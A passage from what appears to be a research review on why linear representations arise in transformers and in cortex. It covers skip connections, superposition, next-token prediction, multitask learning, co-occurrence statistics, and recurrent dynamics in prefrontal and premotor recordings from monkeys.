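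After equally long training, the models without skips scored higher in 8 of 12 comparisons. Removing skips raised the single-layer score on VOC2012, a dataset of everyday objects, from 56.3 to 62.3 under AdamW. On ADE20K, which has more cluttered scenes, the score fell from 23.7 to 22.5. Ji and colleagues suggest that such scenes require information at several scales, which skips provide by mixing early layers into later ones. When the probe could use several layers at once, removing skips raised scores on all three datasets under AdamW but lowered them on all three under SOAP.

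These mixed results show that a transformer can have linearly readable classes without a residual stream, though they don't show that removing skip connections makes codes more linear. The small transformer that Saurez, Lee and Har trained had skip connections but often lacked a linear code for its answer. Skip connections therefore seem to be neither necessary nor sufficient for linear readability.

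A feature's direction can change at each block, because the new starting weights make attention rotate its input by a random amount that differs from block to block. Unlike networks with decayed shortcuts, these networks therefore start training without the shared coordinate system that skip connections provide. Training might restore one, but Ji and colleagues did not check whether a probe fitted at one layer works at another.

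### Do skips change what a network learns?

Ji and colleagues treat skip connections mainly as a training aid that good starting weights can replace. In *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025) argue that skip connections also change which functions a network can represent and which it tends to learn.

Consider a layer with a single unit that outputs max(0, *x*). It turns both −1 and −2 into 0, so later layers receive the same input for both. With a skip connection, it outputs −1 and −2. Choosing other weights doesn't help, because max(0, *wx* + *b*) always maps some range of inputs to a single value. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand show that, in general, a network without skips can't reproduce one with skips at the same width and depth. It can if each layer is twice as wide and has an additional linear step.

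To separate this effect from ease of training, they took trained networks and made some of the nonlinear units linear. In one version they converted units channel by channel, so that some signals passed through many nonlinear steps and others through few, much as in a network with skips. In the other they converted whole layers, so that every signal passed through the same number of nonlinear steps. The first version consistently performed better, even where ease of training was unlikely to matter. They suggest that the gap between networks with and without skips may never close completely. The 80.8% that Ji and colleagues reached is some evidence against this, at least for a 12-layer vision transformer.

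The argument affects how to interpret the other experiments, even though performance isn't one of the four claims about linearity. If skips change which features a network learns, removing them affects those features as well as additivity. A network without skips might then lack a linear code for a concept because it never learned the concept, rather than because it needed a residual stream to code it linearly.

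### Language models without skips

Almost all of this evidence comes from vision, and most of it concerns class labels. Interpretability researchers want to find and control concepts such as sentiment or honesty, which are less clear-cut than categories such as "dog" and "lamp".

Some language models have no skip connections. Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, trained 24-layer models with and without skips on educational web text. With the same training algorithm, the model without skips averaged 43.5% on eight tests of commonsense reasoning, and the model with skips averaged 45.2%. Both models are weak. Each scored about 51% on WinoGrande, where guessing would score 50%.

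The study is about compressing models, so it examines how activity is distributed over individual units. Activity included extreme outliers in networks with skip connections, but stayed close to a bell curve in networks without skip connections that had suitable starting weights and training. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a layer without a skip connection replaces each unit's value with a combination of many others, and such combinations tend towards a bell curve. A skip connection also passes on the old value, so any outliers remain.

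Concepts could still have directions despite the bell curves, because outliers in single units are a poor guide to linear codes. For example, rotating the activation vector (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.1, 7.1), which spreads the extreme value over two units. If the readout weights rotate too, from (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71), the readout is still 10.

The study's main experiments measure accuracy, compression and the distribution of activity. They do not include concept probes or steering vectors, so they test none of the four claims about linearity in language models without skips. The other experiments described here do not test these claims in such models either.

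Some newer designs keep the residual stream but change how it combines layers' outputs. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in 2024, carry several copies of the stream and learn how strongly to mix them. Attention residuals let each layer take a learned weighted average of earlier layers' outputs instead of their plain sum. Both designs multiply earlier contributions by single numbers, which can change their size but not their direction. Like decayed shortcuts, they are better suited to testing whether features persist than whether layers need a common coordinate system.

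A more decisive experiment would train two language models equally well on the same text, one with skips and one without, and use linear probes to look for the same concepts in both. If linear codes depend on the residual stream, the probes should do worse in the model without skips, even within a single layer. If the stream only gives the layers a shared basis, the probes should do about as well in both models within a layer, and the model without skips should do worse only when researchers reuse a direction from one layer in another.

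## Causes that brains and language models could share

Networks with and without skip connections can both have linear codes, so the residual stream can't be the only cause. The main candidates for causes that cortex might share are how units combine their inputs, how many features a layer has to represent, what the network learns to do, and how its data are structured. These candidates are compatible, and they explain different kinds of linearity.

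### Reading by weighted sums

An artificial unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a nonlinear function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that units like this favour linear codes. If a variable lies along a direction, a unit in the next layer with the right weights can respond to it in a single step.

The variable that is "on" when exactly one of two units is active takes longer to read. If the units have activities *a* and *b*, one new unit can compute max(0, *a* − *b*) and another max(0, *b* − *a*). The variable is the sum of these two outputs, which is only available a layer later.

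Elhage and colleagues add that simple layers tend to represent features as directions. A unit that matches its input against a template responds more strongly when the match is better, so its activity grows with the feature. They present it as an intuition that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient, and they give an example of a network that uses one. The argument also applies to networks without skip connections. It predicts linear readability only for variables that the next layer uses directly, and the direction can differ at every layer because each layer has its own weights.

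Neurons in cortex also combine weighted inputs, but much of the combining happens in dendrites, the branches that receive signals from other cells. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* models each branch as an ordinary unit, with the cell body adding up the branches' outputs:

*h* = σ(*w*₁ · *x* + *b*₁) + σ(*w*₂ · *x* + *b*₂) + … + σ(*w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ)

With two branches, such a neuron could compute max(0, *a* − *b*) + max(0, *b* − *a*) and so read the "exactly one" variable by itself. Some evidence suggests that human neurons can do something similar. According to *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, Gidon and colleagues found dendrites in human cortex whose response does not simply rise with their input. In a model based on those recordings, this response was enough to distinguish "exactly one" from "both or neither". *Biophysical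 and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the dendrite responded to either of two input pathways but not to both together, while the cell body, which determines what other neurons receive, behaved more like an "or". So the neuron computed "exactly one" internally without necessarily passing the result to other neurons.

Dendrites weaken the parallel because they let a neuron read some nonlinear codes in one step, so other neurons have less need to use linear ones. But a neuron is more fairly compared with a transformer's whole feed-forward network than with a single artificial unit, and the network can read the "exactly one" variable too. Reading that variable takes two dendritic branches or two hidden units, whereas reading an on/off variable along a direction takes one. Branches may also be scarce. In the same modelling work, a human neuron's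 dendrites could generate about 25 local spikes independently, compared with 14 for a rat's. Weighted-sum reading is thus a plausible shared cause of readability, though in both systems it favours linear codes without requiring them.

### Many features in few units

A layer may need to hold more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, and they trained small networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network gave the two most important directions at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time (80% sparsity), it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

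Features that share units interfere with one another. Suppose three features lie along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), evenly spaced around a circle, and each unit in the next layer reads one feature along that feature's direction. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If each unit outputs zero when its reading is negative, the two false readings disappear. If the second and third features are both present, they partly cancel, and their readings fall to 0.5 each. If all three are present, the activity is (0, 0), and no decoder of any kind can detect them.

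How much interference a layer can tolerate depends on how its features are read. Elhage and colleagues treat a linearly stored feature as one that the next layer can access, and Garg and colleagues cite them as an example of conflating linear storage with accessibility. If at most *k* of *m* possible features are active at once, unrestricted decoding needs only on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) units. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) units, and that on the order of *k*² log *m* are enough.

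The *k*² term arises because interference from the active features adds up. If ten features are active and the total error must stay below 0.5, each can contribute only about 0.05. Doubling the number of active features halves the overlap permitted between directions. Random directions in a layer of *d* units typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so halving the overlap takes about four times as many units. Adding possible features requires far fewer extra units, because large overlaps between random directions are exponentially rare. Going from a million possible features to a trillion only doubles *k*² log *m*.

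The lower bound rules out any arrangement of directions that does much better than random directions. Adding a threshold and an increasing nonlinear function to each readout doesn't help much, so the limit also applies to ordinary artificial units. It does not apply to readouts with several nonlinear branches.

Garg and colleagues also show that a feature's readout direction can be almost at right angles to the direction that carries it, even when every feature is linearly readable. This can't happen if both vectors have lengths close to 1. Otherwise, a decoder fitted to cortex or to a language model may reveal little about the direction that carries the variable.

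None of this shows that crowding makes storage linear in the first place. The informal argument that it does is that interference causes more predictable errors in linear codes. Suppose that other features add 0.2 to a signal. A linear reading is then off by 0.2 whether the true signal is 0 or 3. If the reading depends on the square of the signal, the error is 0.04 at 0 and 1.24 at 3, so the effect of one feature depends on the level of another. This argument is reasonable but far from a proof, and Garg and colleagues leave linear access to nonlinearly stored features as an open problem. Their bounds also show that crowding alone would favour nonlinear decoding, which needs far fewer units. Crowding favours sparse, nearly perpendicular directions only if decoding already uses weighted sums.

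It is unclear how many features cortex represents relative to its number of neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025, *From superposition to sparse codes*) think the possible features of the world probably outnumber even the neurons in visual cortex. But Johnston and Fusi (2023, *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*) describe codes in early sensory areas as nonlinear and high-dimensional. This suggests that these areas spread variables over many neurons instead of compressing them into a few. The parallel with language models may be better for some cortical areas than for others.

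### Learning to predict the next token

A training objective could produce linear codes regardless of the network's internal structure. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a simplified model of text in which a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each word. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so *king* or *queen* could follow.

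Each context has a vector *f* and each word a vector *g*. A word's score is the dot product *f* · *g*, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The softmax function then turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The total cancels when we compare two words:

ln(*p*(king) / *p*(queen)) = *f* · (*g*(king) − *g*(queen))

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the two words. Jiang and colleagues prove that if these log-odds are the same in every context that leaves gender open, and for every pair of words that differ only in gender, then the differences between the paired word vectors are parallel. For example, if the male word is always three times as likely as the female word, the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. If two such contexts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), then *king* minus *queen* must be (1.1, 1.1) in that plane, and so must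 *man* minus *woman*. The theorem doesn't determine the differences along directions that these contexts don't use.

The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but real concepts often aren't. For example, the odds of a male word are different for monarchs and for nurses. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is too strict for language, and turn to gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error.

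Their second argument uses contexts that settle a concept such as gender. If a context makes clear that the next word is male, *queen* should have probability zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With this kind of loss function, gradient descent is known to converge on the direction that separates the male contexts from the female ones by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender.

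Suppose that male contexts have the vector (2, 1) and female contexts have the vector (−2, 1). The direction (1, 0) separates them with the widest margin. If *king* minus *queen* starts at (0, 1) and *man* minus *woman* starts at (1, −1), training makes the first entry of both differences grow without limit while the second shrinks towards zero. The two differences therefore become nearly parallel, even though they started in quite different directions.

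The proof uses a simplified error function and two contexts whose vectors stay fixed. A further theorem shows that if the context vectors are trained too, the difference between them gradually lines up with the difference between the word vectors. In less restricted simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts and trained word and context vectors to predict them. Word differences for the same concept had average cosine similarities of 0.97 to nearly 1, although the concepts were not independent. In Llama 2, the difference between French and Spanish contexts lined up better with the matching difference between words than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations.

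Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure comes from learning conditional probabilities and is not specific to an architecture. Their proofs give each context its own vector in a lookup table, so the results do not depend on how a network computes that vector. The main limitation is that, by leaving out this computation, the proofs cover only the vectors at a language model's output and not those in the middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing and steering.

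The conclusion is also slightly too broad, since scoring words by dot products is an architectural choice. Saurez, Lee and Har trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output, and it often lacked a linear code for its answer. We would expect this if linear structure requires a linear output as well as a prediction task.

For cortex to share this cause, some part of the brain would have to choose between alternatives by comparing weighted sums, and learning would have to keep widening the gap between the sums for right and wrong answers. Psychologists often use a softmax to describe how animals choose between options of different value, but a formula can fit choices without being an objective that shapes the code in cortex. It is also an open question whether cortex learns by anything like gradient descent.

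Klindt and colleagues make a more general argument that doesn't depend on next-token prediction. They draw on identifiability theory, which studies when a learner must recover the variables that generated its data. They argue that networks that learn to classify, whether biological or artificial, recover these variables up to a linear map. The argument assumes that the network finds the best possible solution, that its activity preserves all the variables, and that every variable matters for the task. They show that a vision transformer's vector for an elephant plus its vector for a pink ball comes close to its vector for a picture of both. The same pattern held in ten further examples, but not in the raw pixels. This is evidence of additivity in an artificial network, and extending it to cortex also requires assuming that brains learn something close enough to classification.

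### Learning many tasks at once

Johnston and Fusi ask what happens when one network has to solve many tasks about the same things. They call a code abstract if a linear readout learned in one situation works in another. For example, a readout that separates red from blue berries of one shape should also work on berries of a different shape. In this report's terms, an abstractly coded variable keeps a fixed direction across contexts.

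Johnston and Fusi simulated stimuli that varied along five hidden variables. One network scrambled the variables into a code with nearly 200 effective dimensions, in which only about 4% of units were active at a time. A second network learned up to a few dozen yes-or-no tasks from this code. Each task split the space of the five variables in two with a randomly placed flat boundary. They then fitted linear decoders on one half of the space and tested them on the other half.

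The scrambled code was already linearly readable within a region. A decoder fitted and tested in the same region did well, but it did much worse in the other half of the space. After the second network had learned eight tasks, decoders for a new yes-or-no distinction were over 90% correct in the untrained half. After nine tasks, decoders could also recover more than 80% of the variation in a variable's exact value there, even though no task had asked for exact values. The tasks thus added a fixed direction to a code that was already readable.

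When the network was trained on a single task, it kept only the answer to that task, and its activity collapsed onto one line. With ten tasks about five variables, the answers are correlated because they all depend on the same variables, so a code with about five dimensions can serve all ten tasks. In general, training on *P* tasks about *D* variables strengthens a part of the code with roughly min(*P*, *D*) dimensions. This reasoning doesn't rely on skip connections. Abstract codes emerged in networks of different widths and depths, and also with reinforcement learning, where the network learns from rewards.

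This result depends on the tasks, which all had flat boundaries, so a linear code was bound to be useful. Johnston and Fusi tested how much this mattered by dividing the space into a grid and randomly assigning each cell to "yes" or "no". Networks that learned only these grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract code. But networks that learned 15 tasks with flat boundaries kept a strongly abstract code even when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks. The natural world may well present a similar mixture, where some decisions follow simple variables and others are arbitrary.

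Of the candidate causes, learning multiple tasks has the most obvious counterpart in the brain. Animals use the same information to find food, avoid danger and recognise one another, and neuroscientists have recorded abstract codes in several brain regions. But Johnston and Fusi note that hardly any experiments have animals perform more than a couple of tasks, so the recordings fit the theory without showing that multiple tasks caused the codes. Language models also face many overlapping problems, since predicting different words in different contexts requires the same facts about gender, number or place. The simulations used tasks chosen to have flat boundaries, however, and the problems language models face may not have them, so it is uncertain how well the results carry over.

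### Regularities in the data

Some linear structure may simply reflect patterns in the data. Word2vec learns from how often words occur near one another. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, build on earlier work that expresses what it learns in terms of a table with one entry for each pair of words:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = 2(*r* − 1)/(*r* + 1)

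Here *r* is how often the words *i* and *j* occur together, divided by how often they would by chance. The entry is 0 for words that occur together at the chance rate and 1 for words that occur together three times as often. Word2vec's vectors capture the table's leading eigenvectors, which are its strongest patterns.

How often two months occur together depends mostly on how far apart they are, so January relates to February much as June relates to July. The strongest patterns in a co-occurrence table with this symmetry are waves, which place the months' vectors on a circle. In an idealised version, January, April, July and October lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A linear readout of the first coordinate can separate winter from summer, but that coordinate is 0 for both April and October, so representing the month takes a two-dimensional subspace. Historical years form a rippled,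 open curve, and a linear probe can recover the year more precisely when it uses more of the waves.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal activity of large language models. The shapes remained in word vectors even after the researchers removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. They attribute this to the many other words that also vary with the season, which means the months' positions don't depend on the months alone. They also describe a related 2025 result by Korchinski and colleagues, who derive the parallel differences between word vectors from attributes, such as gender, that influence co-occurrence more or less independently.

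Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the approach to categories. They used WordNet, a database that records, for instance, that a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism, and found that words closer together in it co-occurred more often. From this they derived that the strongest patterns should separate broad categories and weaker ones should separate finer categories. In a small tree of organisms, one pattern separated plants from animals, and the next two separated birds from fish and flowers from trees. The same order appeared in word2vec and in the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B.

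The co-occurrence explanation competes with explanations based on usefulness. One earlier explanation was that the direction from *bird* to *fish* should be perpendicular to the direction for *animal*, because a model should be able to switch between kinds of animal without making the text less about animals. Nava and Wyart show that co-occurrence alone makes such directions approximately perpendicular. Perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that concepts in a model or a brain are arranged this way because it is useful.

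The proofs apply to word vectors. For language models, the only evidence is that the observed shapes match the predicted ones. Still, the match is hard to attribute to the residual stream, because word2vec doesn't have one.

Brains learn from sights and sounds, which have regularities similar to those in word counts. Nearby places look alike, and members of a category tend to turn up in the same surroundings. In simple models of Hebbian learning, where connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, neurons also come to respond to the strongest patterns of correlation in their inputs. Cortex could therefore arrive at a similar geometry without a softmax or a residual stream. If it did, the resemblance to language models should be closest for variables such as place, time and category, whose regularities in the world are reflected in text, and weaker for variables that matter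 to a body but rarely show up in writing, such as the force needed to lift a cup.

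## How recurrent cortical circuits produce linear codes

Neuroscientists commonly model recurrent circuits with an equation in which the state changes by addition, as it does in a transformer. This conflicts with the separate-causes argument, in which recurrence is an alternative to additive updates. A recurrent circuit can hold a variable along a fixed direction without a residual stream, but with different connections it can also produce a sharply curved code.

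### A leaky residual update

The equation describes how the state of a circuit changes over time:

τ d*r*/d*t* = −*r* + *W* *f*(*r*) + *u*

Each entry of the vector *r* represents the total drive to one neuron. The function *f* converts drive into firing rates. For *f*, *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (2024) uses tanh, which levels off at both ends, much as real firing rates have limits. The matrix *W* holds the connection strengths, so *W* *f*(*r*) is the input that the neurons give one another, and *u* is the input from outside the circuit. The term −*r* is a leak, so without any input the state decays towards zero, with about 37% of it remaining after a time τ.

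To simulate the equation, researchers advance time in small steps of length Δ. Writing α for Δ/τ, each step is

*r*(*t* + Δ) = (1 − α) *r*(*t*) + α (*W* *f*(*r*(*t*)) + *u*(*t*))

If τ is 100 milliseconds and each step is 10 milliseconds, α is 0.1. The new state is 90% of the old state plus an added term, whereas a residual block keeps 100% of its input and adds its output. Unlike a transformer, the circuit also uses the same weights at every step, and its steps are moments in time instead of layers.

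Because of the leak, a vector added once shrinks to about 35% of its size after ten steps. This resembles the networks with decayed skip connections, where fading early contributions often made classes easier to read. But recurrent connections can cancel the leak. Suppose a neuron excites itself with weight *w* and *f*(*r*) = *r*. Each step then multiplies its activity by 0.9 + 0.1*w*, so the activity stays constant if *w* is 1, shrinks by 1% per step if *w* is 0.9, and grows by 1% per step if *w* is 1.1. A recurrent circuit therefore has to keep renewing a feature that a transformer would carry forward unless some layer removed it.

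Without the leak, the two kinds of update can be identical. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, start from the recurrent network

*h*(*t*) = *K*(*h*(*t* − 1)) + *h*(*t* − 1)

Laying out a recurrent circuit's steps one after another gives a residual network in which every layer has the same weights. Liao and Poggio wanted to explain how the visual system manages with about half a dozen areas when residual networks can have more than a thousand layers. They suggest that each area uses its own connections repeatedly, which makes it equivalent to a much deeper network.

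They tested this by forcing the layers of residual networks to share weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the networks kept most of their accuracy. A network with two interconnected recurrent stages and shared weights beat the ordinary residual networks it was compared with, despite having fewer parameters. Performance generally fell unless each step had its own normalisation statistics, so the steps weren't quite identical. The experiment shows that recurrence can replace the separate layers of a residual network on this task, but not whether visual cortex uses recurrence that way.

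Cortex may also have connections that more literally resemble skips. *Serendipitous connections* cites evidence that signals from the thalamus reach layer 5 of cortex, usually considered an output layer, as well as layer 4, where they usually enter. That wiring would let the original input join the processed signal, but the evidence doesn't establish that later stages receive the input intact.

### How connections single out a direction

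Addition alone did not guarantee linear codes in the residual stream, and it doesn't guarantee them here. The connections have to favour some directions over others, and the easiest place to see how they do so is near a fixed point. This is a state at which the leak, the recurrent input and the outside input cancel, so the circuit stays where it is. For small displacements from that state, the curve *f* is close to a straight line, and a displacement *z* follows

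τ d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *W* *S* *z*

where *S* multiplies each neuron's entry by the slope of *f* at the fixed point. This is a linear system even though the full circuit is nonlinear. Some patterns of displacement shrink, others grow, and others rotate. A pattern that *W* *S* returns at exactly full strength stays where it is, because the recurrent input replaces what leaks away.

Suppose two neurons have all four connection strengths (including each neuron's connection to itself) equal to 0.5, and slopes of 1. The connections turn (1, 1) into itself, so this pattern persists, but they turn (1, −1) into (0, 0), so that pattern decays. A state of (3, 1) is 2 × (1, 1) plus (1, −1), so it settles at (2, 2). The readout weights (0.5, 0.5) give 2 throughout.

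Every state with two equal entries is a fixed point of this circuit. These states form a line, and the circuit returns to the line after a disturbance, so neuroscientists call it a line attractor. Two brief inputs along (1, 1) move the state twice as far as one, so the position on the line is a running total. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) traces a long history of explaining evidence accumulation this way. Such a circuit has a fixed direction and additive contributions because it must hold a total while activity in other directions decays.

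Larger circuits can confine their activity in a similar way. A thousand neurons have a million possible connections, but suppose that each strength is a product of two numbers, *W*ᵢⱼ = *m*ᵢ*n*ⱼ. The recurrent input is then

*W* *f*(*r*) = *m* (*n* · *f*(*r*))

which always points along *m*, whatever the neurons are doing. The vector *n* reads a weighted sum of firing rates, and *m* writes the result back, much as a transformer layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. The pair of neurons above is an example, with *m* = (1, 1) and *n* = (0.5, 0.5). A sum of a few such products is a low-rank matrix, and it confines the recurrent input to a few directions. Activity in any other direction has to come from outside or it leaks away.

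*The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* (2023) describes networks whose recurrent connections split into effective input and output weights of this kind. The algebra shows what low-rank wiring would do in cortex, but finding that recorded activity stays within a few dimensions doesn't by itself establish that cortex is wired that way, because inputs from other areas could also keep the activity in those dimensions.

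### Monkeys judging motion or colour

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) used these ideas to explain a decision. They trained two macaques to judge either the main direction of motion or the main colour of a cloud of moving dots, depending on a cue. The monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. Motion and colour often favoured different targets, so the monkeys had to ignore the irrelevant feature.

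Mante and colleagues recorded from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps control gaze. They recorded most of these in separate sessions, then combined the average responses. Individual neurons typically responded to a mixture of choice, motion, colour and context. The researchers kept the 12 directions along which the combined responses varied most, used linear regression to find a direction for each of the four variables, and made these four directions perpendicular.

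As the monkey watched the dots, activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two targets. Motion and colour also moved it along their own axes, further when the evidence was stronger, and these deflections faded before the dots disappeared. Context shifted the whole pattern to a different part of activation space but barely changed the directions of the axes. One set of axes described both contexts, which is stronger evidence for fixed directions than finding the axes at all, since regression will return an axis for almost any variable. Refitting the motion, colour and context axes at each moment also explained about as much variance as keeping them fixed.

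Activity in prefrontal cortex still reflected the irrelevant evidence. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore moved activity further along the motion axis than moderate motion that it was supposed to judge, yet only the moderate motion had a large effect on the choice. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence before it reaches prefrontal cortex. The result held for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A. In monkey F, the patterns for colour and choice were too similar to tell whether it held for colour.

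To find out how a circuit could ignore an input it receives at nearly full strength, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network on a similar task. Although they did not fit the network to the recordings, it reproduced the main features of the cortical activity, except that its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the inputs did. In each context, the network's fixed points lay approximately on a line along the choice axis.

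How far an input finally moved the state along this line depended on a direction called the selection vector. Suppose the line runs along (1, 0) and the state starts at (0, 0). A brief pulse of motion evidence would move the state to (1, 1), while a pulse of colour evidence would move it from (0, 0) to (1, −1).

| Context | Selection vector | State after a motion pulse settles | State after a colour pulse settles |
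| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge motion | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Judge colour | (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Both pulses initially move the state equally far along the line. The weighted sum given by the selection vector then determines where the state comes to rest. If the sum is 2, the circuit doubles the initial movement, and if it is 0, the circuit undoes it. The direction that carries the choice stays the same in both contexts, but the weights that determine which evidence moves the state along it change.

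Context is added to the network like any other input, but it can change those weights because it moves neurons to points on the curve *f* with different slopes. These slopes determine how the circuit responds to small displacements. In a purely linear circuit, context would shift the state without changing the response to motion. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step for context to change which inputs enter its linear code.

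As with the image classifiers, training through a linear readout forced the network to make its answer linearly readable. The network's match with cortex supports the idea that whatever reads prefrontal activity also uses something like a weighted sum. If so, cortex and language models would share one cause of their linear codes.

### Two mechanisms that fit equally well

Mante and colleagues compared their network with cortex by looking for the same qualitative features in both. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models directly to the same recordings. In one model, context could change the recurrent dynamics but not the inputs, as in the trained network, and in another it could change the inputs but not the dynamics. These two models fitted about equally well, and much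 better than one in which context could change neither.

The version with changing inputs needed only modest changes. Irrelevant motion was on average 38% weaker than relevant motion, irrelevant colour was 22% weaker than relevant colour, and the input directions turned somewhat. Small adjustments in the areas that supply prefrontal cortex could therefore explain the choices, even though the irrelevant evidence still arrives. When Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted both versions to the artificial network's activity, they again fitted equally well, although the network's inputs were known not to change with context. Average activity evidently can't identify the mechanism, so the team proposes briefly disturbing the neurons. Many disturbances should grow before they fade if the dynamics change with context, but simply fade if the inputs do.

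The fits also suggest that a single line attractor is too simple. They needed 13 to 18 dimensions, although the task has only four variables. Between 35% and 55% of the patterns in the fitted dynamics decayed slowly, compared with 20% to 22% in fits to the artificial network. Evidence first built up along directions in which activity decayed or rotated within a few hundred milliseconds, and only later along a stable direction 18 degrees from the choice axis that Mante and colleagues had found. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) had also reported two phases, but with the rotation in the later one.

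The dynamics within each context were close to linear, which is the most useful result for the question of linear codes. A more flexible model, which let an input affect activity at any other time in an arbitrary way, did little better. The comparison is limited because both models assume that the effects of different inputs add, and both were fitted to averages over correct trials, which could hide nonlinear behaviour on single trials.

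Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield have argued for stronger filtering, in which prefrontal cortex compresses the irrelevant variable in both humans and macaques. *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (2023) reviews this claim and accepts that a different explanation by Mante, Sussillo and Newsome is more likely for the monkey data. The human evidence comes from brain scans, which measure blood flow rather than the activity of individual neurons.

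### Readouts that transfer between conditions

In the motion and colour task, one direction represented choice in both contexts, as in the abstract codes that Johnston and Fusi simulated. Chung and Abbott describe evidence for abstract codes in animals from Bernardi and colleagues (2020), whose task switched without a cue between two sets of stimulus-response pairings. In prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, the direction that separated two conditions was similar in both contexts.

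This result relies on the parallelism score, which compares the directions in which a variable changes activity in different contexts. If the variable changes activity by (1, 0) in one context and (2, 0) in another, the directions are perfectly parallel. If the second change is (0, 2), they are at right angles. Even when the directions are parallel, the two contexts may need different cut-offs between "yes" and "no". If the second context also adds (5, 0) to every state, the weights (1, 0) still order the states correctly, but the cut-off has to move by 5.

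Bernardi and colleagues also found parallel directions in artificial networks trained on the task, and Johnston and Fusi's abstract codes didn't depend on recurrence. So the animal recordings show that brains can reuse a readout across contexts, but not that recurrent dynamics are the reason. The demands of the task explain this at least as well.

### One decision variable behind many responses

A variable can also have simple dynamics when the neurons that encode it have complicated responses. In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2023) studied two monkeys that judged whether a checkerboard had more red or green squares and answered by touching a target. Some neurons in premotor cortex, which helps prepare such movements, ramped up or down as the monkey decided, but most had more irregular responses.

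Genkin and colleagues modelled these responses with a single hidden variable that drifts randomly towards one of two choices. Each neuron has its own curve relating the variable to its firing rate, and they fitted the curves and the dynamics together. They also fitted each neuron separately. Among neurons for which this fit succeeded, 102 of 117 in one monkey and 66 of 67 in the other showed the same kind of dynamics. The variable moved smoothly towards the correct choice but had to cross a barrier to reach the wrong one. This suggests two stable end states, one for each choice.

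Neurons recorded at the same time also seemed to follow the same variable. In the monkey with enough data for this test, the variable inferred from the other neurons explained 15% of the variation in a neuron's spike times, compared with 4% for that neuron's own average response. The samples were small, with a median of six neurons per session in one monkey and four in the other. Still, the inferred variable predicted the choice on 88% of trials in the first monkey and 72% in the second, even though the model was fitted without the choices.

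A linear readout can still work when responses curve like this. Suppose a decision variable *x* runs from −1 to 1, and two neurons have firing rates *x* + 1 and 1 − *x*². The activity follows an arch from (0, 0) through (1, 1) to (2, 0). Subtracting 1 from the first neuron's rate gives *x* exactly, so a readout with fixed weights is enough. But the first half of the decision changes the activity by (1, 1) and the second half by (1, −1). These changes are at right angles, so no single direction represents the variable throughout the decision. Adding the readout direction (1, 0) at the middle of the arch produces (2, 1), a state that never occurs in the decision, so steering along the readout could have unexpected effects.

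### Population codes that curve sharply

The arch fits in a plane, but De and Chaudhuri (2023) show in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* that many familiar codes need far more than two dimensions. They study neurons that each respond most strongly to a preferred value, such as a place in a room, and less to values further away. They define a code's linear dimension as the number of dimensions a flat subspace needs to capture a chosen share of the variance, such as 80%.

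If each of ten neurons is active only in its own tenth of a corridor, the activity moves from (1, 0, 0, …) to (0, 1, 0, …) and so on as an animal walks along it. Each new pattern is orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so a flat subspace needs 8 dimensions to capture 80% of the variance, even though position is a single variable. Covering a room at the same resolution takes 100 neurons and 80 dimensions, and adding height takes 1,000 neurons and 800 dimensions.

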